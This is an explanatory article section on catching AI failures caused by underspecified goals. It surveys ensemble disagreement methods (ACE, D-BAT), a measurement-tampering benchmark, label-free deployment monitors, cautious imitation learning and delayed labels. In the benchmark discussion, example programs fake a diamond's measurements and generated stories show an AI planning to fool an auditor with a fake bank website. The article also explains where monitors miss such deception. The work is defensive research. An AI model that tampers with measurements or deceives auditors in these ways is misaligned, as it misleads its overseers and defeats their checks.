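ACE's test on measurement tampering shows how disagreement can be used once failures have entered the data. The task comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In one of its datasets, each example is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. When all three indicate a diamond, the example is a *real positive* if the diamond is still there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. A program might produce a fake positive by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond and overwriting the functions that report shine and description.

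Daniels and colleagues also used a dataset of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that must earn a certain profit. In some, the system plans to fool the auditor, for instance with a fake bank website. In both datasets, the pool mixes real positives, fake positives and other cases, and ACE has to separate "the outcome was good" from "the measurements look good".

Daniels and colleagues measured each method's AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones:

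| Dataset | Model | Fake positives in the training pool | Probing for tampering | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen-350M | 2,000 of 20,000 | 0.985 | Within 0.01 of probing, above DivDis |
| Generated stories | Pythia-1B | About 500 of 3,400 | 0.961 | Below probing, well above DivDis |

The probing method has extra information because it learns from pool examples whose measurements contradict each other, which often means that tampering only partly worked. These examples make up another 15% of the pool in the diamond dataset. ACE ignores the pool's measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it could help against an agent too careful to leave failed tampering attempts behind.

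Two features of the test made the task easier for ACE. Its lower bound on the disagreement rate was 0.1, almost exactly the share of fake positives in the diamond pool. The agent also never tampers when the outcome is good, so the hypotheses could differ in only one direction, and the researchers built this into the loss.

The result is good evidence that ACE can separate the two hypotheses when about a tenth of the pool consists of successful deceptions. But an agent would have to fool its overseers about 2,000 times to supply such a pool in deployment, so the test doesn't show that ACE could catch the first attempt.

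### Asking when the members disagree

The system has to stop before acting to catch a first failure. Suppose it acts only when all members of the ensemble agree and otherwise asks a person. This works on inputs like those in the pool, where training made the members differ. On a new kind of input, it works only if they happen to differ there too.

The date-stamp example shows how this can go wrong when the task is to recognize deserts, which have always appeared with a stamp so far. D-BAT might produce one member that uses the stamp and another that uses the animal. The camera settings then change:

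| New photograph | Stamp member | Animal member | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel in a desert, no stamp | Pasture | Desert | The system asks |
| Cow in a desert, no stamp | Pasture | Pasture | Wrong answer, no question |
| Cow in a pasture, stamp | Desert | Pasture | The system asks |
| Camel in a pasture, stamp | Desert | Desert | Wrong answer, no question |

Whether the system issues a query depends on the animal, which is unrelated to the stamp. No ensemble member uses the desert itself, because the desert and the stamp never appeared separately in the pool.

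Choosing a single member makes this worse. Labels from the old pool would rule out the animal member, leaving the stamp member with nothing to disagree with. Keeping both members would preserve some warnings, but the system would also flag every camel in a pasture and every cow in a desert, even when the stamps are normal.

### Does disagreement carry over to other unfamiliar inputs?

The D-BAT paper contains more encouraging evidence. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as the unlabeled pool, then tested them on CIFAR-100, a different set of photographs with 100 categories. The ensembles had learned labels for only five classes, so they should have had low confidence on these images. D-BAT's top probabilities were mostly below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble and another common method often gave probabilities above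 0.9. D-BAT's accuracy on familiar images was 91.2%, close to the ordinary ensemble's 92%.

In a smaller test, two-member ensembles learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with the digits 2 to 9 as the pool. Ordinary ensembles and D-BAT ensembles both classified about 99% of unblended digits correctly. The researchers then blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, including exaggerated blends that went beyond either digit. The ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between zeros and ones, while the D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about the exaggerated images far from it.

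The satellite-image ensembles of Anumasa and colleagues showed a similar effect. Learning to disagree on blurred images also made them better at detecting unfamiliar images in two other collections.

These results support asking a person about inputs that look unlike the source data. They provide less evidence about inputs that look ordinary. Like the CIFAR-10 pool, the CIFAR-100 images are small photographs of things outside the five labeled classes. But a desert photograph without a date stamp looks much like any other desert photograph, so general unfamiliarity may not be enough to make the ensemble members disagree about it.

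### Monitoring a deployed model

Some monitoring methods look for new disagreement in each batch of deployment inputs instead of relying on disagreement left over from training. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes training extra classifiers to fit the labeled data while contradicting the deployed model on part of the new batch. The method then measures how often they contradict the model on the rest of the batch. If this happens significantly more often than on familiar inputs, the labeled data probably don't determine the right answers for the new ones.

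In the date-stamp example, if a batch contained enough desert images without stamps, an extra classifier could learn to recognize sand and disagree with the member that relies on the stamp. But the monitor must collect a batch before it can raise an alarm, and it needs the original training data.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both the retraining and the stored data in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their method, D3M, replaces the last layer of a network with a probability distribution over possible outputs. For each batch, it draws many sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if this rate is above, for example, 95% of the rates recorded on familiar data.

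In tests that included heart disease, cancer images and hospital deaths, D3M detected harmful changes about as well as standard methods and gave few false alarms on harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove similar guarantees under assumptions about the true labels and how the data change.

They also note that most of the sampled predictions agree with the usual answer because only the last layer varies. To add variety, they flatten the probabilities and draw labels at random, but this doesn't create a new hypothesis. If the earlier layers encode the stamp and discard the sand, no choice of last layer can produce a desert classifier. A single dangerous input would also have little effect, since in a batch of 1,000 it can change the disagreement rate by at most 0.001.

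The choice of loss can also weaken a monitor. Marchant and colleagues compared losses for estimating how far a model could disagree with a deployed one. When they altered half of the target inputs to make the estimates misleading, their own loss produced the greatest disagreement in every case. The other losses therefore underestimated the possible disagreement, and a monitor using one of them could miss a harmful change.

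### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) start from a large set of hypotheses instead of training a few networks to differ. An *imitator* learns to act like a person, the *demonstrator*. It gives each hypothesis about the demonstrator's behavior a weight that rises when the hypothesis predicts the demonstrator's actions well and falls when it predicts them badly.

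Before each action, the imitator consults all the hypotheses with enough weight. A setting $\alpha$ determines how much is enough: a hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each possible action $a$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any qualifying hypothesis $\pi'$ gives it. It asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left:

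$$P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi'} \pi'(a)$$

Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

Before any red door appears, the red-door goal predicts the demonstrator as well as "get the coin" does, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If both hypotheses qualify, they predict opposite actions at the first red door. The lowest probability either one assigns to each action is then zero, so the imitator is certain to ask, even if the red-door hypothesis has the larger weight. In an ensemble of trained networks, by contrast, every member may have learned the red-door goal.

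Cohen and colleagues prove three main results. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, it always qualifies with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often over time. An event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, even while the imitator is still learning.

The last result holds for a single step because, while the true hypothesis qualifies, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrator to choose any given action. Adding the chance that the imitator asks and the demonstrator chooses that action can at most double the total probability. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. Over many steps the small increases can multiply, and the bound on events that are merely unlikely is much weaker.

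The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The set of hypotheses includes the demonstrator's exact behavior. Cohen and colleagues say that this is often unrealistic.
- Someone sets $\alpha$ well below the true hypothesis's starting weight, which nobody knows.
- The effect of an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. This is necessary for the results about events.

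It also assumes that a demonstrator is available whenever the imitator asks, and treats the demonstrator's behavior as the standard, mistakes included.

In a simulation with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, or 4% of the time, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. With equal starting weights, the proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for this simulation. That sum can't exceed the number of steps, 32,768, so the limit is uninformative for a run of this length.

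A cautious imitator is likely to ask the most questions when many hypotheses each differ from the true one on a single occasion. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an extreme case in which the weight of the true hypothesis grows very slowly. Conditional goals form such a set, with one for red doors, one for blue doors and so on, so the imitator might have to ask about every new kind of door. Nobody can maintain exact weights over all the functions that a large neural network could learn, so the method is better seen as a standard for ensembles to approximate than as a replacement for them.

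### When can a team afford to wait?

Waiting for the missing inputs is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, similar cases keep arriving, and someone can label them quickly. The number of mistakes before a correction is roughly the number of relevant inputs per day times the days needed to notice, label and retrain. If ten misleading photographs arrive each day and a correction takes 30 days, the cow and camel classifier makes about 300 mistakes, which would be acceptable on a tourist website.

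Labels can take much longer to arrive in other settings. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the *blind period*. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last months or years for medical predictions. Banks also check new models before using them, which can extend the time between noticing a problem and confirming it to six months or more.

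Monitoring without labels can detect only some of the changes that occur during this period. Solozobov simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels on about 590,000 transactions. A combination of label-free measures detected every change that affected the inputs, but missed changes in which the inputs looked the same and the correct answers differed, as when criminals imitate normal customers. Disagreement between fixed models can't reveal such a change either, because the same inputs produce the same outputs.

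A team can sometimes collect deployment inputs before the system can act on them. Large payment companies commonly run a new model alongside the old one and ignore the new model's decisions until they trust it. This works well for an image classifier, whose answers don't affect which images arrive next. It works less well for an agent, because an agent that isn't allowed to act never encounters the situations its actions would create.

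Retraining cannot fix a first mistake that is irreversible. Cohen and colleagues make a related point about learning to drive. Most theory assumes that the learner gets a new car after each crash, but some learners have only one car. A system in that position must ask before acting, and at least one hypothesis it consults must be right about the new situation. The hardest case is a proxy goal that differs from the intended goal only when nobody can take control away from the system, because the first input to meet that condition would arrive too late for retraining.
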